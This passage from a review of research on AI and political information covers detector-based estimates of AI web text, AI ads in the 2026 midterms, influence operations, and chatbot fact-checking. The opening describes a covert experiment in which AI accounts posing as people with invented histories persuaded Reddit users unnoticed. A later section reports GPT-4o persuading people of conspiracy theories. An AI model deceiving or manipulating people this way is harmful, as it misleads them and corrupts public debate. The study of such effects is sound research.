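The test had some advantages over a survey experiment. Users chose the subject themselves, could read competing replies, and could ignore the AI. Nobody on the forum reported the accounts as suspicious during the experiment, according to Dataconomy's *The Reddit experiment that exposed AI quiet power to persuade* (2025). The test therefore shows that AI can win arguments unnoticed in at least one real online community.

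The comparison with humans is less reliable. VIVE POST-WAVE's *The Secret AI Experiment That Fooled Reddit Users* (2025) reports that the team selected 1,061 posts at random and compared the AI's success rate with that of human commenters. Random selection kept the team from choosing easy posts for the AI. But human commenters choose where to reply, and some may write only briefly, so the difference may partly reflect effort. A fairer test would have randomly assigned posts to an AI or to a person who had agreed to write a full reply.

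A delta also doesn't show how far someone's opinion moved or whether the change lasted. The team decided not to publish the findings.

The forum's moderators condemned the experiment mainly because users had not agreed to it and some of the accounts used invented personal histories. Undisclosed AI comments also broke the forum's rules. Engadget's *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments* (2025) reports that the moderators disputed the need for the experiment, noting that OpenAI had used data from the forum without experimenting on its users. Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level", and Reddit banned the accounts and sent the researchers legal demands.

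A university spokeswoman told The Washington Post (2025) that an ethics committee had reviewed the wider project the year before. The university initially defended its approval but gave the lead researcher a warning, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). The university later said it would investigate how it had assessed the project.

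The experiment on basic income shows that researchers can study hidden persuasion with consent. Participants agreed knowing that persuasion was possible, but not when it would happen or on what subject. However, a warning may weaken the effect researchers are trying to measure.

### What people think of campaigning by AI

Openly using a chatbot may hurt a campaign even if the chatbot is persuasive. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, asked 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in Britain to imagine that a campaign they disagreed with wanted to talk to them about an issue they cared about. They randomly varied whether the conversation would be with a person or an AI chatbot, and whether its aim was to inform or to persuade. The table shows how much each change moved average ratings on a seven-point scale, with the American figure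 first.

| Rating | AI instead of a person | Persuading instead of informing |
|---|---|---|
| Willingness to take part | 0.02, −0.03 | −0.18, −0.23 |
| Acceptability of the contact | −0.58, −0.55 | −0.50, −0.57 |
| Threat to freedom of opinion | 0.19, 0.27 | 0.87, 0.79 |
| Intention to avoid future campaign contact | 0.38, 0.50 | 0.42, 0.56 |
| Negative view of the organisation | 0.55, 0.48 | 0.38, 0.40 |

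Using AI made the contact less acceptable and damaged the organisation's reputation, but it didn't make people less willing to take part. In Britain, people who usually avoid political conversations responded more favourably to a chatbot than others did, at least when asked about taking part. A campaign that uses AI might therefore reach some people who would turn a canvasser away, but annoy others.

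The researchers expected people to object most strongly to an AI that tried to persuade them, but the objections to AI and to persuasion did not reinforce each other. In Britain, each objection mattered less on some ratings when the other was present.

Participants were reacting to an imagined conversation, and stated willingness can be a poor guide to behaviour. They rated their interest at 3.6 out of 7 in the United States and 3.8 in Britain, close to the midpoint. When Chen and colleagues offered people on Meta a dollar to talk to a chatbot, fewer than 1% of those who saw the offer exchanged more than one message with it.

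### Earlier experiments on campaign contact

Researchers were finding smaller persuasive effects outside survey experiments long before chatbots. The earlier review of field experiments found that campaign contact and advertising have almost no average effect on whom Americans choose in general elections. Velez and colleagues' hidden chatbot had an effect of 0.05 points on a five-point scale, which they liken to the small effect of campaign advertisements on how favourably people view a candidate.

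Some forms of contact do work in the field. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch cite experiments in which in-person contact raised turnout more than other methods did, and others in which deep canvassing produced lasting changes even in firmly held attitudes. Those canvassers had long conversations with people who had opened their doors and agreed to talk. The chatbot in the eight-week experiment also had many conversations with its users, but it used only a sentence or two of them for persuasion.

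## Estimating how much public writing and imagery is made by AI

People who never use a chatbot still read news articles, social media posts and political advertisements that chatbots helped write. The amount of such text is hard to estimate. In summer 2026, two research teams ran the same detection software on pages from the same web archive. One found signs of AI writing on 10 percent of English-language pages, and the other put the share at 33 percent. Such estimates depend on where researchers set the detector's cut-off, how they correct for its mistakes, and whether they count text that AI only edited.

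### How detection works

Most detectors are classifiers, which are models trained on many labelled examples to tell human-written, AI-edited and AI-generated texts apart. Open Pangram, a free detector from the company Pangram, gives each text a score from 0 (human) to 1 (AI), and researchers choose the score above which they count a text as AI-written. Binoculars needs no labelled examples. It uses two language models to measure how predictable a text is, because chatbots tend to produce more predictable text than people do.

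The two kinds of detector can give very different results on text that people wrote with AI help. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, tested both kinds on essays and scientific texts written this way. Open Pangram flagged 94.2 percent of them and Binoculars flagged 34.1 percent.

Researchers can also count words across a whole collection instead of scoring each document. Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, found that words such as "delve" and "testament" had more than doubled in frequency on web pages since 2023, and that em dashes had roughly doubled. If people use a set of such words 10 times per 10,000 words, chatbots use them 60 times, and a collection averages 20, the AI share is:

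(20 − 10) / (60 − 10) = 20%

These numbers are invented. The method assumes that people's own writing habits stay the same, but people who read a lot of AI text may start to write like it.

Watermarks and provenance records can help identify AI-made material without relying on writing style. A watermark is a hidden pattern that a developer builds into a model's output, for example by slightly favouring certain words in a way that only someone with the key can test for. A provenance record is signed data attached to a file, usually an image or video, that identifies the camera or program that made it. Either can be strong evidence that AI was involved, but the absence of one proves little. Paraphrasing weakens a text watermark, a screenshot doesn't keep the original file's provenance record, and some models add neither, so a count based on these marks gives only a minimum for the amount of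 AI-made material.

### Judging a document and estimating a share

Researchers can correct the share of flagged texts in the same way as for the fact-checking model HallOumi. Here, sensitivity is the share of AI-written texts that the detector flags, and specificity is the share of human-written texts that it leaves alone:

true share = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

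Suppose a detector flags 10 percent of a collection and has a sensitivity of 90 percent. With a specificity of 99 percent, the true share is:

(0.10 + 0.99 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.99 − 1) ≈ 10.1%

With a specificity of 95 percent, it is:

(0.10 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) ≈ 5.9%

If the specificity were 90 percent, the corrected share would be zero, because false alarms alone would account for every flag.

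The correction works for a collection but not for a single document. With a specificity of 95 percent, only about half of the flagged texts in this example are really AI-written:

0.90 × 0.059 / 0.10 ≈ 53%

The calculation doesn't show which half. In October 2026, the organisers of the Caine Prize for African Writing began reviewing the winning story after a journalist reported that a detector had flagged nearly all of it as AI-generated. The author denies using AI, and a detector's result can't settle whether that is true.

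Bestvater's team at the Pew Research Center ran 62,370 pages through both Open Pangram and a commercial Pangram model. The two models produced similar overall shares and agreed on 96 percent of individual pages, with a kappa of 0.61. Those figures imply that each model flagged about 5 percent of pages, and that the other model did not flag roughly a third of those.

### Why specificity falls on unfamiliar writing

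Developers measure specificity on standard test collections, and it may be lower on other kinds of writing. Visokay and colleagues set Open Pangram's cut-off so that it wrongly flagged 1 percent of human texts in a test collection. On web pages from before 2022, when AI-written text was rare, the detector flagged 4.5 percent of pages in English and 28.5 percent of pages that combined English with another language. The false alarms clustered on particular websites, which suggests page templates caused many of them.

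Better detectors can avoid much of this problem. Pangram's newer commercial model flagged only 2 of the 20,100 pre-2022 pages that Visokay and colleagues tested it on.

Detectors may mistake second-language writing for AI text more often if it relies on common words and set phrases, which make it more predictable. This complicates comparisons between countries. *AI writing on social media is associated with greater engagement and productivity* (Wu, Ng and colleagues, 2026) found higher average AI scores on LinkedIn for users in Brazil, Pakistan and India than for those in the United States and Britain. Users in those countries may use AI more, or the detector may misjudge their writing. Comparing scores for posts written in the same countries before ChatGPT's release would help separate the two explanations.

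### Web pages

Both teams took their pages from Common Crawl, a public archive that saves a snapshot of the web about once a month. Visokay and colleagues analysed 5.1 million pages from 71 snapshots. They estimated the false alarm rate from the pre-2022 pages, separately for different languages and types of site, and sensitivity from collections of labelled text. They estimate that by August 2026, AI had written or edited text on 24 percent of all pages, 33 percent of English-only pages and 17 percent of pages with no English.

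Pew's 10 percent comes from 10,000 English-language pages in the July snapshot, without a correction. Adding one barely closes the gap. Pew's method flagged about 1 percent of pages from before ChatGPT, which implies a specificity of 99 percent. Visokay and colleagues put Open Pangram's sensitivity to fully AI-generated English text at about 72.5 percent. With those figures, Pew's estimate would rise to:

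(0.10 + 0.99 − 1) / (0.725 + 0.99 − 1) ≈ 12.6%

An estimate of 33 percent would require a sensitivity of only about 28 percent. Pew's cut-off seems stricter, since it flagged far fewer old pages, and a stricter cut-off misses more of the lightly edited text. Visokay and colleagues analysed only pages with at least 500 characters of main text, while Pew describes no minimum length. Running both methods on the same pages would show how much each choice matters.

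Visokay and colleagues give an interval of 22.9 to 24.4 percent for their overall estimate, which is too narrow because it doesn't reflect uncertainty about whether the detectors catch the same share of AI text on the web as in test collections. In languages other than English, Open Pangram caught only 36 percent of AI text in tests, all of it from models of around 2023. Each flagged page in these languages beyond the expected false alarms therefore adds nearly three pages to the estimate. The team added Binoculars as a second detector for pages with English text, but their statistical model suggests that it barely distinguished AI-written web pages from human ones, so the result depends mostly on Open Pangram.

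The difference between types of site is more certain than the total amount of AI text. Both teams found several times as much AI text on .com sites as on American government and university sites.

The share is higher among new pages than across the whole web, because much of the web is older than ChatGPT. Pew found signs of AI writing on 35 percent of pages dated after ChatGPT's release, though only 10 to 15 percent of pages have a date that software can read. Graphite, a search marketing company, reports in *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans* that about half of new articles are mostly AI-generated, and that this share has been stable since early 2025. New pages keep accumulating, so the share across the whole web can still rise, as it has in Visokay and colleagues' data.

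### Newspapers and social media

AI writing appears to be less common in newspapers. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) describes an audit of 186,000 articles published online by 1,500 newspapers in summer 2025. Pangram flagged about 9 percent as partly or fully AI-generated. The share was higher in small local outlets and on subjects such as weather. At The New York Times, The Washington Post and The Wall Street Journal, opinion pieces were 6.4 times as likely as news articles to contain AI-generated text. The researchers checked 200 flagged articles by hand and found that few authors or publishers had disclosed any use of AI, so counting labels would miss nearly all AI use.

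Social media is harder to measure because most posts are short, and Open Pangram needs at least 50 words. Wu and colleagues cite a 2026 estimate that AI generated more than 40 percent of long LinkedIn posts. They scored 995,629 posts themselves, but used the average AI score rather than the share of posts that AI generated. LinkedIn data may also provide little evidence about political debate. The fifth of authors with the highest AI scores wrote about politics in 1.6 percent of their posts, compared with 5.9 percent for the fifth with the lowest scores.

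*Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) cites an earlier estimate that AI generated about 2.5 percent of Reddit posts between January 2022 and July 2024. Nearly a year of that period came before ChatGPT's release, so the share was probably higher by the end. The paper also cites crowdsourced data in which AI images made up less than 0.5 percent of Reddit's image posts through late 2023. Those data are too old to show the share in 2026.

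| Material | Source | Sample | Detector | Counted as AI | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages, August 2026 | Visokay and colleagues | 5.1 million pages, 2019–2026 | Open Pangram and Binoculars, corrected | Generated or edited | 24% |
| English web pages, July 2026 | Bestvater and colleagues | 10,000 pages | Open Pangram, uncorrected | Generated or substantially edited | 10% |
| US newspapers, summer 2025 | *AI use in American newspapers* | 186,000 articles | Pangram | Partly or fully generated | 9% |
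| Reddit, 2022 to mid-2024 | Estimate cited in *Machines in the Crowd?* | 982,000 posts | A trained classifier | Generated | 2.5% |

### Advertising in the 2026 midterms

Researchers find AI-made political advertisements mostly by hand. Staff at the Wesleyan Media Project, a university research group, search for advertisements with an AI disclaimer, follow news reports and data from the tracking company AdImpact, and look for AI visuals in the advertisements they already monitor (*Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican*, 2026). They then add up AdImpact's estimates of what campaigns spent to show each AI-made advertisement.

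| Count | Advertisements | Spending | Without an AI disclaimer |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2026 | 33 | About $20 million | 52% |
| Early September | 164 | Just under $80 million | 69% |
| To 11 October | 220 | More than $137 million | More than 70% |

The May disclaimer figure comes from the Wesleyan Media Project's *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion*, and the October figures appear in Rogelberg (2026), *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*. Republican campaigns and groups accounted for 88 percent of the spending in the October count. Deck (2026), in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*, gives a later figure of $187 million for the whole campaign, with 90 percent of the advertisements from Republican-affiliated groups. Deck attributes the $187 million figure to the journalism institute Poynter and says it is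 more than 3,000 times the 2024 total. That ratio fits the Wesleyan group's 2024 figure of less than $50,000, so the two counts may not be independent.

The group says its count is too low. Its staff can't see whether a chatbot wrote the script and may not notice a convincing AI-made background. Advertisements with a disclaimer are also the easiest to find, so the true share without a disclaimer is probably higher. The rise since May could mean that campaigns became less open, or that the group got better at finding unlabelled advertisements.

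A political ad that uses AI without a disclaimer doesn't necessarily break the law. No federal law requires a label. More than 30 states had rules on AI in political advertising by June 2026, according to *AI Restrictions in Political Ads*, but the most common kind requires labels only on deepfakes, which show people doing or saying things they never did.

The spending total is also not a measure of deception. It includes the full cost of showing an advertisement in which AI supplied only a shot of a handshake, as well as one from Ken Paxton, the Republican candidate for the Senate in Texas, in which an AI-generated version of his opponent delivers a made-up monologue about God and gender. Campaigns would probably have bought much of the airtime anyway. All political advertising in the campaign had passed $7 billion by late October, according to Wesleyan Media Project's *Ad Spending Up Sharply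 in Senate Races* (2026), so even the $187 million is less than 3 percent of the total:

187 / 7,000 ≈ 2.7%

### Volume, reach and effect in influence operations

Researchers can measure how much a covert influence operation publishes (volume), how many real people see the material (reach), and whether it changes what they believe or do (effect). AI clearly increases volume, but there is much less evidence about how it changes reach and effect.

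The best-documented case is DCWeekly, a website that the BBC and researchers at Clemson University exposed in December 2023 as part of a Russian-backed propaganda network. In *Generative propaganda*, Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025) studied what happened when the site's operators started using AI. ScienceBlog's *AI Supercharges Russian Propaganda Machine Without Losing Its Punch* reports that the team examined nearly 23,000 articles from before and after the change. The site doubled its output, and its articles remained as persuasive as before.

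This is good evidence that the operators could publish more without making each article less persuasive. It is weaker evidence that AI alone caused the increase, because the operators may have gained staff or money at the same time. It also doesn't show how many people read the articles.

AI developers and social media platforms see different parts of an influence operation. Developers such as OpenAI publish threat reports on accounts they have banned. They can see what an operator asked a model to write, but must search other companies' platforms to find where the text was posted. They also can't see operators who run open-weight models on their own computers. Platforms can see the audience. According to CyberScoop, Meta, the owner of Facebook, called the Russian campaign Doppelganger the largest and most persistent covert operation from Russia since 2017. Yet Meta found that real users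 did little to spread links to a set of fake news sites connected with the campaign, which researchers suspected of using AI. Meta can judge this only for its own platforms, and it has an interest in showing that its defences work.

Simple counts of views, mentions or followers can overstate reach. Operation Overload, a pro-Russian campaign, emails its own fakes to hundreds of newsrooms and fact-checkers and asks them to investigate, according to Reader Supported News' *A Pro-Russia Disinformation Campaign Is Using Free AI Tools*. Some of its views and mentions may come from people debunking it. Followers may also be fake or never see a given post. EDMO, a European network that studies disinformation, describes an AI-made Instagram account called "Rabbi Goldman" that gained about 1.5 million followers with supposed Jewish financial wisdom. Its operators seem to have wanted money rather than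 political influence, but EDMO argues that such accounts can still reinforce prejudice.

### Whether a larger supply misleads more people

If a propaganda site doubles its output but has the same number of visitors, each article may get half as many readers. People have limited time, and there was already far more false material online than anyone could read.

The growth of AI text on the web fits this argument. Visokay and colleagues found that about four fifths of the growth came from sites that few important sites link to, such as those of small businesses. AI text appeared on 27.5 percent of pages in the least connected group of sites and 11.6 percent in the best connected. Someone who followed links at random would therefore see less AI text than the 24 percent average suggests. People also reach pages through search engines and social media, so this is only a rough guide to what they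 read.

But people don't always ignore AI-written content. On LinkedIn, Wu and colleagues found that each increase of 0.1 in a post's AI score went with 1.5 percent more reactions and comments, compared with the same author's other posts. Across the whole scale, that comes to about 16 percent:

1.015¹⁰ ≈ 1.16

Most of the difference in engagement disappeared once the researchers accounted for features such as length and links. People may also use AI for the posts they care about most, so AI may not have caused the extra engagement.

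Coordinated AI accounts are a stronger objection. One operator could run thousands of them, each with its own personality and history, replying to real users and to one another. People judge which opinions are normal partly by what others seem to think, so the accounts could make a fringe view look popular even if no single post persuaded anyone. Older networks of automated accounts were often easy to spot because they repeated the same text, but a language model can word every post differently. In the secret Reddit experiment, dozens of AI accounts went unnoticed for months. Even with no human readers, a larger supply of content could matter if chatbots draw on it, as NewsGuard fears with the Pravda network.

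Counting AI-written posts can't show whether AI accounts do harm by creating a false majority, because any such harm would depend on how the accounts act together. The Reddit accounts argued separately and did not try to create a false majority. Researchers could test for the effect by showing people the same discussion with different numbers of AI accounts on one side, then asking what they think and what they believe most others think. If platforms shared the data, researchers could also compare communities before and after a network of AI accounts is removed.

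## Effects on public knowledge and on the supply of news

Chatbots could leave people better informed even though some of their answers are wrong, because people might otherwise have read something worse or nothing at all. In randomised trials, chatbots have reduced belief in conspiracy theories, and people who used them to research political issues learned about as much as people who used a search engine. But chatbots can increase belief in conspiracy theories when someone instructs them to. Google's AI summaries reduce the number of readers who visit the websites that supply the information, and the effect on journalism is still unclear.

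### How researchers measure belief accuracy

In a typical trial, participants rate how strongly they believe true and false statements before and after using a chatbot. Researchers often subtract the average rating for false statements from the average for true ones and call the result discernment. Suppose someone rates true statements at 70 out of 100 and false ones at 40, for a discernment of 30. If a chatbot lowers both ratings by 10 points, discernment stays at 30. The person has become more sceptical but no better at telling true statements from false ones. In a study that measured only belief in false statements, this would look like a success.

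People can also feel better informed without learning much. *Learning Through Dialogue* (2026), a study of political conversations with a chatbot in the United States and India, therefore measures changes in knowledge and in confidence separately.

Studies of AI voting guides, which help people compare parties' positions with their own views, sometimes rely on users' impressions. In *Learn, Explore and Reflect by Chatting* (2025), users of one such chatbot mostly agreed that they understood the political landscape better after using it, with a median rating of 5 out of 7. People who liked AI or often used chatbots reported larger gains. They may have learned more, or they may have rated the tool more generously. Testing whether chatbot users knew more about the parties than people who used an ordinary voting guide would help to settle this.

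### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

Much of the evidence on belief accuracy comes from trials in which a chatbot argues against a conspiracy theory. *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) started this line of work with 2,190 Americans who believed such a theory. Each person described the theory and the evidence for it. GPT-4 Turbo summarised the belief in one statement, which the person rated from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). The model then tried to refute that person's evidence in three rounds of conversation, while a control group chatted about an unrelated subject.

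Belief fell by 16.8 points more than in the control group in the first experiment and by 12.3 points more in the second. In the first experiment, 27.4 percent of people who discussed their theory ended up below the midpoint of the scale, compared with 2.4 percent of the control group. The effect had not noticeably faded after two months. By contrast, less than half of GPT-4o's effect on political opinions in the *Science* study remained after one month. The difference may arise because people keep hearing arguments on both sides of a policy but rarely hear a new defence of a theory whose evidence has been refuted.

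Later trials also find substantial effects. Velez and colleagues cite the AI Trials Observatory, a continually updated review by Ben Tappin, Luke Hewitt and Kobi Hackenburg (November 2026), which found an average fall in conspiracy belief of 0.45 standard deviations (SD) across nine trials. The 2024 experiments had reported effects of 1.15 and 0.79 SD, but this doesn't necessarily mean that the effect has shrunk, because the figure depends on which SD researchers use. In *Just the Facts*, Costello and colleagues found an SD of 15.6 points before the conversation, when everyone was in the upper half of the scale, and 24.6 points afterwards. The same 10.9-point fall could therefore be either of these:

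10.9 / 15.6 ≈ 0.70 SD

10.9 / 24.6 ≈ 0.44 SD

In the same study, the researchers checked whether the way they measured belief exaggerated the change. The statement participants rated often included their evidence for the theory, so those who gave up the evidence but still believed the theory might have lowered their rating. When the researchers left the evidence out, belief fell by 13.3 points, no less than with the usual statement. Ratings could also fall because people who give a high rating tend to give a slightly lower one the second time. But in an experiment with a control group, belief fell by only 1.4 points in that group, compared with 14.6 points among people who discussed their theory.

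A chatbot has less evidence to draw on just after an event. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments run within days of the attempted assassination of Donald Trump in July 2024 and the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. Talking to a chatbot reduced belief in conspiracy theories about these events by about 7 points compared with an unrelated chat, and by about 6 points compared with reading a list of known facts. After the Trump shooting, when almost nothing was known about the gunman's motives, the chatbot relied less on evidence and more on advising people to wait for more. People became less sure of their theory but did not trust the official explanation more.

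People who had discussed the Trump shooting with the chatbot were less likely to suspect a cover-up when police caught another gunman two months later, but the conversations about Kirk had no detectable effect on beliefs about a church shooting in Michigan soon afterwards.

*AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies* (Dolan, 2025) describes a study in which a chatbot's arguments against conspiracy beliefs worked whether people thought they were talking to a machine or a person.

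### Talking people into them

Chatbots can also argue for conspiracy theories. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), 2,724 Americans each chose a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and GPT-4o argued either for or against it. The table shows how far belief moved in each direction, in points on a 0–100 scale.

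| Version of GPT-4o | Arguing for the theory | Arguing against it |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | +13.7 | −12.1 |
| Standard | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| Standard, with an instruction to use only accurate arguments | +4.8 | −11.2 |

OpenAI's safeguards made little difference, but instructing the chatbot to be accurate cut the harmful effect by more than half. One reason is that the chatbot failed to argue for the theory in about 15 percent of those conversations, and often argued against it instead.

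Even with that instruction, the chatbot could mislead people by choosing suggestive facts and leaving out their context. Its claims scored 90 out of 100 for accuracy when it promoted a theory and 91 when it argued against one. Checking each claim separately would therefore miss most of the problem.

In the first experiment, people rated the chatbot's arguments as stronger when it promoted a theory than when it argued against one, and their trust in AI rose more. But after a second conversation that rebutted the false claims, belief fell to about 6 points below where it had started. The correction came immediately and addressed exactly what each person had heard, which is unlikely to happen when someone is misled outside an experiment.

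### Chatbots compared with web search

Most people who use a chatbot to look up a political issue use one that nobody has told to take a side. *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) tested this kind of use at the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body. The researchers randomly assigned 1,147 people in Britain to use either a chatbot or a search engine to research two of four topics (climate change, immigration, criminal justice and Covid-19). Participants also rated statements about the two topics they had not researched, which showed how much their answers would have changed without the research.

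Research with either chatbots or search increased belief in true statements and reduced belief in false ones. In the statistical model, research widened the gap between belief in true and false statements by 0.26, with an estimated difference of only 0.02 between chatbots and search. Chatbot users also finished about 10 percent faster, averaging 17.9 minutes compared with 19.8 for search users.

The evidence that the two tools are equally good is weaker than the title suggests. The researchers had decided in advance to treat differences between −0.05 and 0.05 as negligible. To show that chatbots and search are equivalent, the whole interval around the estimate should fall within that range, but it runs from −0.09 to 0.13. Chatbots could therefore be about a third less effective than search, or half as effective again:

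0.09 / 0.26 ≈ 35%

0.13 / 0.26 = 50%

In separate experiments with 1,711 people, telling GPT-4o to be persuasive or to agree with the user made no clear difference to what people believed. This doesn't necessarily contradict the large effects in persuasion experiments, because the participants here were looking for facts, and the outcome was their belief in a fixed set of statements, which the chatbot may not have discussed.

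### Grok as a fact-checker on X

Users on X can tag Grok in a reply and ask whether a post is true. In *@Grok Is This True?*, Renault, Mosleh and Rand counted 1.67 million English-language fact-check requests to Grok and a similar Perplexity account between February and September 2025. These made up 7.6 percent of all interactions with the two bots.

Grok's verdicts matched those of human fact-checkers 54.5 percent of the time, and Perplexity's matched 57.7 percent of the time. The fact-checkers agreed with one another 64.0 percent of the time, so much of the disagreement probably concerns posts that are hard to judge. When Renault and colleagues showed people the bots' fact-checks, their beliefs became more accurate by about as much as in studies of professional fact-checking. However, Republicans and Democrats responded differently when they knew that a verdict came from Grok.

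When ChatGPT wrongly called a true headline false, people believed the headline less, according to PsyPost's *ChatGPT fact checks can reduce trust in accurate headlines, study finds*. In the experiment it describes, 2,159 Americans judged 40 political headlines, half of them true. Chatbots are most likely to make such errors when news is breaking. During the war between Israel and Iran in June 2025, fake and recycled footage spread widely, and Grok had trouble verifying it, according to DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025).

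X also has Community Notes, in which volunteers write corrections and a note appears under a post once enough people with differing views rate it as helpful. The bots respond far more often. *Fact-check?* (2026) examined 29,294 posts that users had asked Grok about. Of these, 84.4 percent had no note of any kind and 968 displayed one. Only 55 of the displayed notes were visible before the first question to Grok. But a displayed note reaches everyone who sees the post, while Grok's answer appears among the replies, so counting answers overstates Grok's reach.

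Grok might also weaken the system in which volunteers write notes. Volunteers submitted substantially fewer notes from around the time the Grok bot launched in March 2025. The timing doesn't prove that Grok caused the drop, but volunteers may see less reason to write a note if a bot has already answered.

### AI as a mediator in group discussion

Some researchers use AI to help groups find common ground. The best-known example is Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, which the company's researchers described in *Science* in 2024. Members of a small group each write their opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age. A language model drafts several statements for the whole group, and another model predicts how each member would rank them. The system chooses the draft with the broadest predicted support, then revises it after members criticise it.

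The experiments involved more than 5,000 people in Britain. Participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators 56 percent of the time, a modest preference given that 50 percent would mean no difference. The human mediators were other participants, not professionals. Group members' positions were closer together after the discussion, whereas positions had not moved when Argyle, Bail and colleagues gave people an AI assistant for rephrasing messages.

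The Habermas Machine works from the opinions people give it and doesn't check their facts, so a group could agree on a false belief. A fuller test would also measure participants' knowledge and whether they still supported the group's statement months later.

### Fewer visits to websites

AI summaries can inform people while reducing visits to the sites they draw on. Xu and colleagues cite two studies of this effect. In one, a field experiment, Agarwal and Sen randomly chose who saw Google's summaries. The summaries cut clicks on ordinary search results by 38 percent and increased the number of searches that ended without a click by 33 percent. People who saw them did not report being more satisfied with their searches.

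The two percentages describe the same change from different starting points. Suppose 54 of every 100 searches already ended without a click and the other 46 led to one click each. A 33 percent increase brings the first group to about 72, which leaves 28 clicks:

(46 − 28) / 46 ≈ 39%

Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan estimate that Google's summaries reduced traffic to English-language Wikipedia articles by about 15 percent. Their study is a quasi-experiment, meaning that they did not control who saw the summaries and had to find a comparison group. Such a study could compare each article with the same article in a language for which Google did not yet show summaries. As with the comparison of states with earlier and later primaries, the estimate would be wrong if something else had changed in only one group, for example if English speakers had also started asking ChatGPT instead of Google.

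The 38 percent figure doesn't mean that news sites lose 38 percent of their readers, because many searches show no summary and people also reach sites in other ways. If summaries appeared on a fifth of the searches that lead people to a newspaper, and each lost 38 percent of its clicks, the newspaper's search traffic would fall by about 8 percent:

0.20 × 0.38 ≈ 7.6%

Publishers report a similar decline. In a survey by the trade group Digital Content Next, the median publisher's traffic from Google Search was 10 percent lower over eight weeks in mid-2025 than a year earlier. There are more extreme cases, though not from sites that cover politics. The travel blog The Planet D closed after its traffic fell by 90 percent, and the music site Stereogum blamed AI summaries for the loss of 70 percent of its advertising revenue.

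### From lost visits to less journalism

Lost traffic harms public debate only if it leads to less or worse reporting. Publishers do risk losing advertising revenue, since Xu and colleagues found advertising on at least half of the pages that Google's summaries cited. But a newspaper funded by subscriptions may lose little when someone no longer clicks to check a football score, though it may lose much more if readers never discover the articles that would have persuaded them to subscribe. Political news may be partly protected for now, because Google shows fewer summaries for political searches.

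Wikipedia carries no advertising, but it relies on some of its readers to become volunteer editors or donors. A 15 percent fall in traffic could therefore eventually weaken it, even if its articles are just as good today.

To detect harm to journalism, researchers would have to count reporters, original stories and visits to courts and council meetings, and check the quality of the work. They could then compare outlets that relied heavily on Google before its AI summaries arrived with similar outlets that did not. Newsrooms were already shrinking in many countries, so researchers who only compared the periods before and after would attribute to AI some cuts that would have happened anyway. The effect could also take years to appear, as publishers may use up savings before they cut staff.

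If reporting declines, AI answers will probably get worse too, because chatbots make more mistakes on topics with few reliable sources. A town without a newspaper could become one of those topics.

### Measuring the public as a whole

Surveys can track public knowledge and trust by asking new samples of people the same questions every year. They can also measure polarisation as the gap between the average opinions of opposing groups. An overall average can hide changes in this gap. Suppose half the population averages 40 on a 0–100 opinion scale and the other half averages 60, and chatbots that agree with everyone push the groups to 30 and 70. The overall average stays at 50, but the gap doubles from 20 points to 40.

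In the British experiments, Luettgau and colleagues found no clear change in trust in institutions, experts and the media after people researched a topic with either a chatbot or a search engine. People did move slightly towards progressive views, but by about the same amount with both tools.

The diversity of views people encounter is harder to measure because it depends on what they look for as well as what they find. *Generative Echo Chamber?* (2024) randomly assigned people to research a controversial topic with a search engine or a conversational search tool. Those using the conversational tool asked questions that leaned more towards their existing views. If millions of people did the same, they could each receive accurate answers but see fewer opposing views.

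Trust can also change because people know that fakes exist. The Social Science Research Council's *New Synthesis Report* describes a review of experiments with 33,801 participants. In more recent studies, people found AI-written misinformation more credible but were more sceptical of fake images and videos. That scepticism helps against deepfakes but could also lead people to dismiss genuine footage.

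Even a clear national trend wouldn't show whether chatbots caused it, because they spread at the same time as changes in social media, the economy and political leadership. Gradual launches allow a better comparison. Google's AI summaries were available in seven countries in 2024 and 229 countries and territories by 2025, so researchers with suitable surveys could compare places that got them earlier with places that got them later.

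### Why election results can't show AI's effect

Nobody can rerun an election with the same candidates, economy and campaign but without AI, and a one-point shift in the result could have dozens of causes. The result alone, whether surprising or not, therefore can't show whether AI had an effect.

Assessments after elections mostly count visible incidents. Britain's Alan Turing Institute identified 16 viral cases of AI-made disinformation or deepfakes in the 2024 British general election, and 11 in that year's European Parliament and French elections combined. Meta reported that AI content made up less than 1 percent of the misinformation fact-checkers identified on its platforms around major elections in 2024. Princeton researchers Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined 78 political uses of AI from that year's elections and found no intent to deceive in half of them.

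These counts support Simon and Altay's conclusion that the predicted flood of deepfakes did not arrive in 2024. They provide little evidence about private conversations with chatbots, which outsiders can't see, or about text that nobody recognised as AI-written.

The figures published soon after the 2026 American midterms show much more use of AI, particularly in campaign advertisements, but they measure campaign spending and chatbot use, not changes in votes. On the platform Velez and colleagues built, only about 0.7 percent of conversations in the two months they studied before the midterms were about the elections. That makes a large effect through chatbots less likely, though a small one could still decide a close race.

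Researchers could learn more by randomly giving some voters access to a chatbot months before an election, then comparing their knowledge, trust and votes with those of other voters. Such a trial would still miss part of the effect on the public, because the control group would read the same AI-assisted news, see the same advertisements and talk to friends who use chatbots.
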